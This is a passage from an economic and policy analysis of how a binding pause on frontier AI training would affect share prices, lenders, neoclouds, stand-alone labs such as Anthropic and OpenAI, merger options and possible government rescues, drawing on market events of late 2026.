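Oil prices and interest rates cannot easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose while chipmakers fell, since all of them faced the same rates. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, hyperscalers could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue would keep growing while their spending fell. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it cut back on new warehouses and its cash flow rose sharply. Chipmakers and neoclouds such as CoreWeave don't have that option, because their revenue comes from the hyperscalers' spending.

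In McCluskey's model, hyperscalers lose 34% of their value. The two views differ over whether the money saved on construction would outweigh the growth lost later. In a pause, hyperscalers would probably experience both, with the savings coming first. The savings would be smaller than Luria suggests for any company that had already signed leases or ordered chips. Still, September's prices suggest that 34% is too pessimistic for companies with large profits from other businesses. Those prices also support McCluskey's estimate that chipmakers would lose more than hyperscalers.

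The investment firm Bernstein thought investors were worrying too much. In comments reported by Caixin, it argued that a slowdown was not a pause, and that demand for AI chips came mostly from inference and exceeded supply. The first argument would not apply if governments imposed a pause. The argument about inference still would, and if it is correct, McCluskey's 56% fall for chipmakers is probably too large.

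Anthropic's accounts give some reason to doubt Bernstein's view. Serving customers made up at most 27% of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and its own use of Claude was only part of the rest. Bernstein may be right about the industry as a whole but wrong about the stand-alone labs, which have ordered huge amounts of capacity for the years ahead. A chip shortage would help the labs during a pause, because other customers could take over some of their unneeded capacity, though probably at lower prices.

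### Did Chinese companies fall less?

Chinese AI shares fell about as much as American ones. Memory chipmakers are the closest comparison because they sell similar products. China's CXMT fell 4.0%, compared with 5.3% for Micron in the United States and 4.1% for Samsung in South Korea. Such a small difference between individual companies on one day doesn't mean much.

The labs can't be compared this way because Anthropic and OpenAI had no public share price on September 14, and Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax are the only stand-alone labs in these figures, and both companies' shares fell further than Nvidia's.

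Their fall is surprising, because the news should have helped them if investors cared mainly about competition. Leading American labs were offering to slow down, and no Chinese lab had done so. According to Roytburg, the analyst Dan Ives argued that day that other developers could use the time to catch up, and noted that China was not slowing down. Investors in Hong Kong may have feared that demand for AI would weaken everywhere or that China would also regulate, or they may have been selling anything connected with AI. Whatever the reason, bad news about American AI also hurt Chinese labs with private shareholders.

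### How long the falls lasted

The Nasdaq made up its losses within the week. Market analysts had predicted on Sunday, September 13, that the fall would be short-lived because demand for computing exceeded supply, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026). AMD, another American maker of AI chips, was up about 3.5% on Tuesday morning, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). Venema's *Stocks Soar as Fed Uncertainty Fades* (2026) reports that technology shares led a broad rally on Thursday, after the Federal Reserve had raised rates.

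The Nasdaq rose 0.7% in the week of the sell-off, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). On September 21 it closed at a record, and AMD's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies, fell 1.7% in the week of the sell-off and was still down about 1% after the gains of September 21.

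Falling oil prices and bond yields helped the recovery, just as rising ones had made the sell-off worse. Investors also had evidence that AI spending was still growing. On September 18 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast that the number of AI chips the company sells would double within a year, according to The Brussels Times. Huang could not offer that reassurance during a binding pause, so September's quick recovery is a poor guide to how long prices would stay down.

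SoftBank did worse over the following weeks. By October 22 its market value had fallen to half its peak. Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026) attributes the fall to rising borrowing costs, the risks of funding investments with debt, and tougher competition in AI.

The September falls were not large for chip shares. The main chip index was down almost 6% on the morning of September 14. In early July it had lost 12% in two days without any talk of a slowdown, because investors were moving money into software companies, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days as investors hunted* (Constantin, 2026). In November chip shares had their worst sell-off since 2020, which Moadel (2026) blames on political fear in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*.

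### OpenAI's two-week halt in August

On August 19, Yicai reported that OpenAI was suspending training of its frontier models for two weeks because its safety systems could not keep up with their progress.

There is no sign that this moved share prices. Nvidia's shares fell for seven trading days in a row that month, but the decline began around August 14, several days before the report, and investors were also nervous about the company's coming results. On August 27, after Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year, its shares rose 8.7%. This added $442 billion to its market value, more than twice what it lost on September 14.

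The valuation formula suggests that the halt was too short to have a noticeable effect on share prices. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying all of a company's profits by two weeks reduces its value by about 0.4%, and Nvidia's shares often move by more than that in an hour. Only one lab had stopped, and it had said when it would restart.

### What a 3.4% fall says about a pause

Investors on September 14 were reacting to a somewhat higher chance of a pause, and most of them probably still thought a pause was unlikely. Luria told Roytburg that the labs had announced no moratorium on training and that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". If nothing else had affected prices, a company's share price would have fallen by the increase in the probability of a pause multiplied by the loss the company would suffer in one.

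Nvidia's 3.4% fall in September does not show that a pause would do little damage, because the size of the fall also depends on how much more likely investors came to think a pause was. If a pause would cost Nvidia 56% of its value, as McCluskey estimates for chipmakers, the fall would mean that investors had raised the probability of a pause by 6 percentage points. If a pause would cost Nvidia only 17%, the same fall would mean a rise of 20 points. Nobody can tell from the share price alone which figure is closer to the truth.

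The only later price for an American stand-alone lab comes from Anthropic's share sale in November, two months after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Investors paid about 55% more for the company than they had in May. Revenue had grown very quickly since May, and neither Amodei's proposal nor any law had yet stopped Anthropic from training its next model.

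## Would lenders and investors pull their money out?

A lower share price doesn't take cash out of a company. When one investor sells Nvidia shares, another buys them, and Nvidia's bank balance stays the same. A lower share price hurts a company when it needs new money, because its new shares sell for less and lenders charge more interest or refuse to lend. A pause would therefore do the most harm to companies that had to raise money while it lasted.

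The last three months of 2026 show what can happen when money for AI becomes scarce without a pause. Borrowing became much more expensive for neoclouds and data-centre projects, but the richest hyperscalers were barely affected, and Anthropic completed the largest stock-market listing on record. Most of the money that lenders and investors kept out of AI appears to have stayed in the United States.

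### Where would the money go?

"Capital flight" could mean that money leaves AI for other American industries, leaves the United States, or moves to Chinese AI. Only the last would directly help China's labs.

Investors had begun to favour other American industries before the sell-off. In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described buyers of highly rated bonds as cautious about AI companies and eager to lend to banks and industrial firms. Stock investors later showed the same preference. On the afternoon of December 4, the S&P 500 was down 1.5% even though more of its companies had risen than fallen, according to AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A shift like this hurts AI companies, but the money stays with American banks and funds, which could put it back into AI after a pause.

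Investors do not appear to have been leaving the United States altogether. If they had been, they would probably have sold its government bonds too, and the interest rate on those bonds would have risen. The ten-year rate was 5.31% in early October, according to Dong's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It had fallen to 5.02% by December 4, when investors were buying government bonds for safety, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A weak jobs report also pushed rates down that day, so the evidence is only suggestive. Other countries' stock markets also offered AI investors little safety. South Korea's main share index fell 5% on December 4 and Japan's fell 2.7%. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) attributed these falls to the large number of AI and technology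 companies in both markets.

Very little American money could move to Chinese AI, because both governments restrict it. The United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025, as Lily Mae Lazarus reported in Fortune in May 2026. The US Treasury's original rules exempted publicly traded shares, which would include those of Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong. But buying those shares from another investor gives the companies no new cash.

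China added its own restriction in late April 2026. Its main economic planning agency told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money in funding rounds without explicit government clearance. Lazarus traces the instruction to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, which had reportedly alarmed officials in Beijing. Because China requires clearance rather than banning the money outright, officials could relax the rule if their labs ran short of money, but the American ban would still apply.

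Neither restriction targets investors from other countries, but Chinese AI companies raise fairly small sums by American standards. Fortune estimates that deals in Chinese AI have totaled $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, about an eighth of what Anthropic's listing raised in one day. If a pause also covered China, Chinese labs would have no new models to offer these investors either. If only the US paused, Chinese labs would become more attractive, though most American investors still couldn't fund them.

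### How a fall in share prices becomes a credit problem

The technology giants at first paid for most of the AI build-out from their own profits, but companies now borrow much of the money. Dong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related borrowing worldwide in 2026 had passed $575 billion by early October, with hyperscalers responsible for only 40% of it.

Unlike shareholders, lenders get back only what they were promised even if a company does extremely well, so they care mostly about whether it can make every payment. A falling share price worries them because it is a sign that future income may be lower than expected, and because a company with cheap shares can't easily sell more of them to repay its debts.

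*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (2026), by Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, describes how Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is financed. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. A separate company called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion, roughly 90% of the project's value, and Meta's rent helps to repay it. The project takes in $1.12 for every $1 of debt payments due, so it could miss a payment if its income fell by more than about 11%.

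Meta's leases can run until 2049, but Meta is allowed to leave when they come up for renewal every four years. If it left, the venture would sell the assets, and Meta would have to make up the difference if they sold for less than an agreed minimum. The lenders are therefore relying on Meta to keep renewing the leases or to be able to cover that difference.

A loan of this kind can go wrong in several ways:

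- **Too few tenants.** Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. The rating agency S&P signalled that it might downgrade Meta, and gave the same warning about the bonds behind Hyperion and another Meta data centre in Texas. An investor who had lent to both had less protection than two separate projects would suggest.
- **Loans that don't match the contracts.** One CoreWeave loan lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it, so CoreWeave has to find more business before the loan ends. Other projects have the opposite problem. Dong reports that some have short-term bank loans and leases of 15 to 19 years, and will need new loans between 2028 and 2032.
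- **Chips that lose value.** Lenders often have the right to seize chips if the borrower defaults, but chips lose value much faster than buildings. A lender who seized them during a crash would be selling old chips when few companies wanted any.
- **Debt that is hard to see.** Oracle has discussed having a separate company borrow money, buy chips and lease them to it, so that Oracle need not borrow more itself. The loan would stay off Oracle's balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes, but Oracle's rent would repay it.

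The debt behind Anthropic's chips is similarly easy to overlook. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company itself owed only $6.2 billion when it listed. But Dong reports that, for Anthropic's chips, Broadcom had begun arranging $42 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first, and Blackstone was leading another $18 billion of riskier debt. The total of $60 billion is up from the $36 billion under discussion in June. If lenders withdrew, the main effect on Anthropic would come through its suppliers, which could struggle to pay for capacity they had promised to deliver.

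Credit can become scarce even if nobody defaults. Schmedders argues that if a few large customers cut their spending plans, investors might mark down shares, bonds and private loans together. Lenders would then hesitate to finance new projects or replace old loans. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning in November. A pause would very likely cause such cuts, because companies would no longer need extra capacity for bigger training runs.

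### The sell-off of October to December 2026

The trouble first appeared in the debt market. In early October, SpaceX, Oracle and Broadcom sought more than $150 billion in about a week, counting Broadcom's deal for Anthropic. Companies were offering more AI bonds than investors wanted to buy at the old prices.

Investors then worried most about CoreWeave. Its shares fell 15% on October 14, and its bond due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) noted that investors treat CoreWeave as an early warning for AI shares in general.

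The price of insurance against default also rose sharply. An investor who buys this insurance, called a credit default swap, pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if the borrower defaults. The fee for Oracle reached a record 288 basis points, or $2.88 a year to insure $100 of its bonds, according to *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The fee for CoreWeave, which owed nearly $50 billion, passed 1,000 basis points, or $10 a year per $100.

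If bondholders recovered 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, those fees would imply about a 21% chance that Oracle would default within five years and about a 57% chance that CoreWeave would. The true odds are probably lower, because part of each fee compensates the insurance seller for taking the risk.

Some large lenders had already started selling. The bond investor Pimco had put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data centre and $10 billion into debt for one used by Oracle. Schmedders reports that by late October it had cut both holdings by about half, at a profit. Other investors bought that debt, so the projects lost no funding. But a lender that has just reduced its holdings is unlikely to want to make the next loan.

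Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) found that in November some banks that had been lining up to lend a few weeks earlier also became reluctant, even when Anthropic or Google guaranteed the deal. The change came within days, amid a market selloff. By November 5 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, had lost $2.5 trillion of value and entered a correction, meaning it was at least 10% below its peak. Banks were also reluctant because they had already lent a great deal to AI companies that year.

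Nvidia's shares fell by more than 29% between the end of October and November 20, taking about $1.4 trillion off the company's value, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). The neoclouds Nebius and Iren each fell by more than 35%. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was still up 103% from a year earlier.

AI shares recovered somewhat in the last week of November, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

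The selling resumed on December 4, after investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia fell 7.8%, and Oracle's shares dropped to their lowest price in more than three years. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months. When OpenAI goes public, it may have to sell shares to investors who have just seen its growth stall.

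### Other reasons for the fall

Worries about AI spending drove much of the sell-off. The consultancy Gartner projects a $4.9 trillion gap through 2030 between AI revenue and what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. But several other things went wrong in the same weeks.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports that a foreign-intelligence effort had targeted him, and returned later that month. By November 25, Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion of value since its October peak, but less than half of that, nearly $1 trillion, was lost after the scandal broke, according to *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026). The crisis also mattered for debt, because S&P warned that it might cut Nvidia's credit rating. Nvidia has promised to buy, until 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, and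 that promise is worth less if Nvidia is weaker.

The Democrats won control of Congress in early November's midterm elections, and investors expected tougher regulation of AI and more oversight of data centres. This part of the sell-off is the most relevant to a pause, because investors were reacting to possible legal limits.

Inflation was 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and traders expected the Fed to raise interest rates in December. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for everyone and tend to lower AI share prices, as they did in September.

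No published figure separates these causes. Comparing borrowers is more useful than looking at the total fall, because they all faced the same inflation and election result.

### Which companies could still raise money?

The sell-off affected companies that already earned large profits differently from those that would have to repay their debts out of future revenue. Reuters measured this difference using credit spreads, the extra interest that borrowers pay above the rate on a safe government bond. The figures below are median increases in spreads over the three months to early December. Most come from The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026), which summarises the Reuters analysis. The neocloud figure comes from another summary, CFi's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026).

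| Borrower | Increase in credit spread | Extra yearly interest on $10 billion of new debt |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds such as CoreWeave | 557 basis points | $557 million |
| Oracle | 178 basis points | $178 million |
| Data-centre projects | 118 basis points | $118 million |
| Chipmakers | 30 basis points | $30 million |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points | $15 million |

The last column applies only to new loans, since the interest on most existing bonds is fixed. Neocloud bonds yielded about 17.5% by December, and few businesses could afford to borrow much at that rate. Oracle's spread rose far more than those of the other large cloud companies because its debts are much bigger than the cash it generates. The increase was trivial for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

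Even the riskier companies could sometimes borrow if they offered better security, meaning assets that lenders could seize if the borrower failed. Nebius abandoned a planned bond in October but took a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured on its assets. CoreWeave planned to avoid expensive unsecured borrowing and take cheaper loans secured on its Nvidia chips.

Anthropic had no trouble selling shares. It priced them at $83 on November 18, above its announced range of $70 to $78. About 98% of the shares were new, so nearly all of the money went to the company. The price briefly fell below $83 in the following week, but on December 4, while other AI shares were falling, it reached its highest level since the listing.

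Investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in the same month that some banks hesitated to lend against its guarantee. Shareholders were paying for the chance that Anthropic would become far more valuable, and lenders would gain nothing from that. A pause would remove much of the growth that attracted the shareholders, so the success of the listing is weak evidence that Anthropic could sell more shares during a pause. The listing does protect the company, though, because shareholders can't ask for their money back, whereas a lender can demand repayment when a loan falls due.

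### How would a legal halt differ from a loss of confidence?

In the autumn, investors could move their money from weaker AI companies to stronger ones. On December 4 they sold holdings in companies tied to OpenAI, and for a while they invested in Anthropic. A binding pause would stop every lab's training at once, so no lab could attract money by promising a better model than its rivals. Companies with large profits from existing products, which the debt market already prefers, would be the most able to raise money.

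By capping training, a pause would also reduce demand for data centres that already exist, unlike the construction moratoriums that investors began to fear after the elections. According to Reuters, the research firm Baird thought that construction delays or moratoriums could hurt Oracle and CoreWeave. But a ban on new building would also make finished data centres scarcer, so their owners could charge higher rents.

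Much would then depend on the lease terms. In November, lenders were already checking when large technology customers could reduce or cancel their commitments. A clause that let a tenant leave if the law changed would make no difference in an ordinary crash, but it could determine whether the borrower defaulted in a pause. Without such a clause, the tenant would still owe the rent, and the lender would be safe as long as the tenant could pay.

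If a pause had a believable end date, lenders would know roughly when demand for training would return, which they wouldn't know in a crash. A bank whose borrower couldn't repay on time might then extend the loan rather than seize thousands of chips and sell them cheaply. If governments gave no date, or kept postponing it, the bank would have much less reason to wait.

A pause's starting date could matter as much as its length. A one-year pause that began in early 2027 would end before the chip loans Dong describes came due. The first of those loans would come due during the two-year pause in McCluskey's model, which begins in 2028, and borrowers would need new loans when their lenders were most worried.

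Lenders would probably react before a pause began. In November some banks changed their minds within days of an election, before Congress had passed any new AI law. Serious negotiations between the United States and China could prompt the same reaction months before an agreement took effect. Companies that expected a pause would have good reason to borrow early and for longer, if lenders still offered those terms.

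## Which American labs would survive, merge or need rescue?

In a pause, neoclouds would probably be the first American AI companies to fail, and smaller labs would be the first to look for buyers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would survive a halt of any likely length, and Anthropic could last more than a year even without revenue. OpenAI is harder to judge because it has not published its accounts, but its revenue had stalled by December 2026, so it looks like the weaker of the two big stand-alone labs.

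When an AI company fails, its chips, models and researchers still exist. The effect on American AI depends on who takes them over and whether the researchers stay together.

### What would fail first?

| Type of company | Examples | First thing to fail in a pause | Who might buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giants with their own labs | Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Plans for new data centres | Nobody would need to |
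| Stand-alone labs with large revenue | Anthropic, OpenAI | Payments on long computing contracts, once cash runs low | A hyperscaler or chipmaker |
| Smaller labs with little revenue | Thinking Machines Lab, World Labs | The next funding round | A larger lab that wants the staff |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave, Nebius | Replacement of old loans | Lenders, or the largest customers |

The hyperscalers can protect themselves by building less. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) put their cash and liquid assets at more than $350 billion. He expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to spend about $700 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. Halving that spending for a year would save about as much as their reserves. Oracle is the weakest of the five because of its debts. Ramzanali predicted that in a crash these companies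 would stop construction, especially of data centres owned by other companies. That would pass much of the damage to developers and neoclouds.

CoreWeave could run out of money while its existing customers were still paying. It has almost $11 billion of debt due in 2027, according to *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026). Its revenue grew by 168% in the year to the third quarter, but its quarterly interest bill of $846 million was more than twice its adjusted operating income.

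CoreWeave plans to pay for most of its needs through 2027 with project loans, customer prepayments, supplier credit and its own cash flow, as the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors reported in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026). Customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals. Each project's income goes first to its lenders, and the parent company gets what is left. During a pause, few customers would order and prepay for new capacity, so the parent could default on its own debts even if most of its projects were sound.

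SpaceX has a related problem because it could soon lose the rent Anthropic pays it, and it leases some chips itself. One of those leases reportedly requires it to pay even if the equipment fails (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, *CoreWeave*). Its rocket and satellite businesses would help it absorb the loss, but its AI business would suffer more than SpaceX's size suggests.

The smaller labs have little income, and many of their investors are paying for a first competitive model. A pause might not stop these labs from training, because the legal limit could be well above the size of their models. They could then narrow the gap with the leaders while the leaders were paused, but they would need investors willing to pay for a model that could not legally become the best.

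### Four ways to consolidate

The simplest route for a lab in trouble is a takeover. If Anthropic's value fell by as much as McCluskey's model predicts for frontier labs, it would still cost about $467 billion. Only a few companies could afford that, and they would probably pay mostly with their own shares, which would also have fallen. OpenAI might be cheaper. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* was written when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and one commenter suggested that Microsoft could absorb OpenAI if it failed. The author agreed that OpenAI would probably shrink or find a buyer, but thought its failure would pull down other labs whose investors had believed the same story.

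A larger company can also hire a lab's team and license its technology without buying the lab. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived as a much smaller business. This kind of deal would suit the smaller labs, whose researchers are worth more to a buyer than their customers are. It would suit Anthropic less, because the buyer would want its revenue too.

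Lenders can become owners by swapping their loans for shares. Anthropic has little debt of its own, so its suppliers would matter more than its lenders. American bankruptcy law lets a company reject many of its unfinished contracts, and the suppliers can then claim damages alongside other creditors. If Anthropic went bankrupt and rejected its computing contracts, Google and Amazon would have some of the largest claims. They might accept shares as payment and end up owning much of a company they had already invested in.

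The last route is to sell the assets separately. Bankruptcy judges can approve the sale of a data centre free of its former owner's debts. Ramzanali expects the most likely sellers to be neoclouds and companies set up to own individual data centres, and expects courts to auction some sites at steep discounts.

### What competition law would allow

The Clayton Act forbids takeovers that may substantially reduce competition. Google would struggle to defend a purchase of Anthropic because both companies train frontier models and sell them to many of the same businesses. Amazon competes less directly with Anthropic in frontier models, but regulators could worry that if it bought Anthropic, it would stop rival clouds from selling access to Claude.

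A buyer has a better chance of getting a merger past an antitrust challenge if the target is a "failing firm". The buyer must show that the target will soon be unable to pay its debts, could not recover by reorganising in bankruptcy, and has tried and failed to find a buyer that would harm competition less. Anthropic would not meet the first condition until it had spent most of its cash. A pause with a fixed end date would make the second condition harder to meet, because a court might think a lab could reorganise and wait for training to resume.

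A president who favoured a merger could decline to challenge it, but state governments and private companies could still sue to stop it. Hiring a team and licensing its technology instead avoids some of these difficulties, but such a deal can still be treated as a merger, as Britain's competition authority did with Microsoft's deal with Inflection. It cleared that deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much, reasoning that would not apply to OpenAI.

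Foreign buyers would face a separate national security review, so in practice a large lab would have few possible buyers. Most would be American giants that compete with the lab, supply it or already own part of it.

### Would cheap computing cushion the survivors?

Some people expect a crash to help the labs that survive it. Another comment on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a lab can cut training and research quickly, but a cloud company needs years of rent to recover the cost of a data centre. When labs cut back, cloud companies have too many chips and must lower their prices, perhaps until rent covers little more than electricity and operations. Labs can then serve customers more cheaply and support themselves with revenue from their existing products until investors return. The venture capital firm Sequoia made a similar argument about start-ups, predicting that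 cheaper computing would mainly hurt investors.

This argument depends on labs cutting their training, and a binding pause would force every lab to do that at once. Its weak point is the assumption that labs can stop paying for the computing they no longer need.

Lower computing prices would help labs that rent month by month more than they would help Anthropic. Anthropic could save up to $20 billion a year by letting its short-notice rentals lapse, but it has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the first year alone. If the market price of computing halved, a rival without contracts could rent the same capacity for about $35 billion.

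CoreWeave's contracts suggest how hard it would be for other labs to get out of their computing deals. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as "take-or-pay", meaning that customers owe the money for available capacity even if they don't use it. Cape Fear Advisors found four ways such a deal can end or change: CoreWeave delivers late, one side breaches the contract, both sides agree to change it, or it expires. A customer cannot use the first two just because it has less work for the chips, so a cap on training would not be enough to release a lab from its contract.

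A contract is hard to renegotiate when the supplier has borrowed against it. Under one CoreWeave loan, a change that cuts the contract's value by 3% or more triggers a special repayment provision. Google and Amazon can pay for data centres from their other profits, so they have more freedom than CoreWeave to give a struggling customer a discount.

If a pause delayed construction or chip deliveries, some customers could end their orders with computing providers. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave lets OpenAI end an order, and recover its unused prepayments, if events outside either company's control delay the order by 30 days. A pause that interrupted the supply of chips could therefore be easier on the labs' finances, and harder on the neoclouds', than one that only capped training.

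Long contracts also have the advantage of lower prices. CoreWeave charges more than $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity on short contracts, but $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. Short-term prices could therefore fall by more than a third before they dropped below what its long-term customers pay. This gives some protection to labs with flexible contracts or cheap long ones, but it would not rescue a lab that had ordered far more computing than its existing products could use.

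### The telecoms collapse of 2000 to 2002

The United States has been through a similar collapse. In the five years after Congress opened up the telecoms market in 1996, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, much of it in fibre-optic networks. They expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. By July 2002, 23 of them had gone bankrupt.

Suppliers had helped to inflate the telecoms boom. Ramzanali notes that Lucent, Nortel and Cisco provided more than $10 billion in financing for customers to buy their equipment. Some network companies also swapped capacity and recorded the swaps as revenue, although no money changed hands. WorldCom's accounting fraud was the largest in American history, and nobody has found fraud on that scale in AI.

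Buyers paid very little for some of the networks:

| Network | Before the crash | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Global Crossing | Listed $22.4 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002 | A Singaporean company bought 61.5% for $250 million in 2003 |
| Tyco's undersea cables | Cost more than $2 billion to build | An Indian company bought them for $130 million in 2005 |
| WorldCom | Listed about $107 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in July 2002 | Creditors took shares in its successor, MCI, which Verizon bought for about $8.5 billion in 2006 |

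The Global Crossing sale valued all of the company's shares at about $407 million, less than 2% of the value of the assets it had listed. A Hong Kong company had planned to join the purchase but withdrew when American officials raised security concerns. Washington therefore influenced who could buy the network, even though it didn't pay for it.

Most of the new fibre lay unused in the ground for years. As traffic grew, the new owners connected more of it and installed better equipment at each end, so the same strands could carry much more data. Level 3, a network company that survived the crash, raised $500 million in 2002 from investors including Warren Buffett's company. It bought several competitors, and in 2011 it bought Global Crossing. The original investors in the fibre lost most of their money, but American internet companies got cheap capacity for services such as online video.

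A pause could produce the same transfer from investors to later users, but AI chips lose their value faster than fibre. Fibre can last for decades, while AI companies commonly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, and critics think even that is too long. On a five-year schedule, a two-year pause would use up 40% of a chip's accounting life. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so an old chip can become too expensive to run before it breaks. Anyone who bought bankrupt neoclouds' chips at a deep discount would have to use them quickly.

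The buildings and their power connections are the closest equivalent to fibre. They would keep much of their value through a pause, and a buyer could install new chips when training resumed.

Demand is the other large difference. The telecoms companies built far more than customers wanted, but AI companies in late 2026 were still paying extra for capacity at short notice. If inference kept growing, customers could take over idle chips much sooner than telecoms customers filled the empty fibre. The telecoms precedent therefore probably overstates both how long capacity would stand idle and how much it would be worth afterwards.

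### What could Washington do?

Defence contracts are the easiest form of support, because the Pentagon already buys AI. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A $200 million contract would cover about one day of the computing payments Anthropic owes in its first year. Contracts large enough to save a lab would need a much bigger budget, and political favour could decide who got them. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

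The government could also lend money or guarantee private loans. In 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to support data-centre projects through measures including loans, loan guarantees and agreements to buy their output. The same year, OpenAI's finance chief said she hoped the government might guarantee financing for chips and data centres. Ramzanali recounts that the company backed away from the remark and the White House rejected the idea. Analysts at J.P. Morgan still thought $1.4 trillion of the AI build-out's funding might have to come from governments or other unconventional sources. Guarantees would help most where debt was the problem, so they suit neoclouds and data-centre projects better than Anthropic.

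The Trump administration now regularly buys shares in companies. It had announced 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025, including a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*). That total would pay for about five months of Anthropic's computing. The Intel stake was also unusual because the government got it largely in exchange for grants that Congress had already funded.

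Trump has also considered taking stakes in the labs. When an interviewer asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The idea began as a way to give the public a share of AI's profits, and Sanders wanted that share to be half. In June no legal mechanism for it existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). A stake would help a lab during a pause only if the government paid for new shares. Taking existing shares from investors would give the lab no cash and might frighten other investors away.

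Government purchases of computing capacity fit a pause better than the other tools. The government could rent capacity that labs no longer needed for training and give it to hospitals, universities or its own scientists. If it took over part of a lab's contract, the lab would save money, the cloud company would still get its rent, and the public would get something useful for its money. Inspectors would have to check that nobody used the capacity for forbidden training.

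Washington can also apply pressure without spending anything. In November 2026 Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang. He said he had assured the directors that, if they did, his administration would not punish the company for possible violations of export or securities laws. His allies had argued that Huang was "too big to fail" (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026, *Too big to fail*). Trump might similarly press banks to extend loans to a failing lab or encourage a rival to buy it. He could do either much faster than Congress could approve a rescue.

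### Should taxpayers rescue AI companies?

Ramzanali argues that Congress should refuse to bail out AI companies, related technology companies or the financiers who backed them. He is writing about a market crash, and he draws his main warning from 2008, when the government saved the banks and then hurriedly passed a sprawling reform. The largest banks are now bigger than before the crisis, and officials still treat even mid-sized ones as too big to fail. If the government does help AI companies, he wants the public to get something of similar value in return, such as shares.

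He would rather governments make use of the failures. They could buy bankrupt data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud that offers researchers computing at a reasonable price. They could also fund useful AI research that companies had dropped and support workers who lost their jobs. He also proposes a legal separation between companies that develop AI and companies that own data centres. That would stop cloud companies from buying struggling labs, which is the most likely form of private rescue.

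Other opponents of a bailout have become more vocal. Matthew Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the industry's demands. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, asked Democrats in November to reject public money for the industry "under any circumstance", in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). Sanders said that the owners of the big technology companies should pay for any rescue, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Democrats had just won control of Congress, so many of the people these campaigns address would vote on any rescue that needed new spending.

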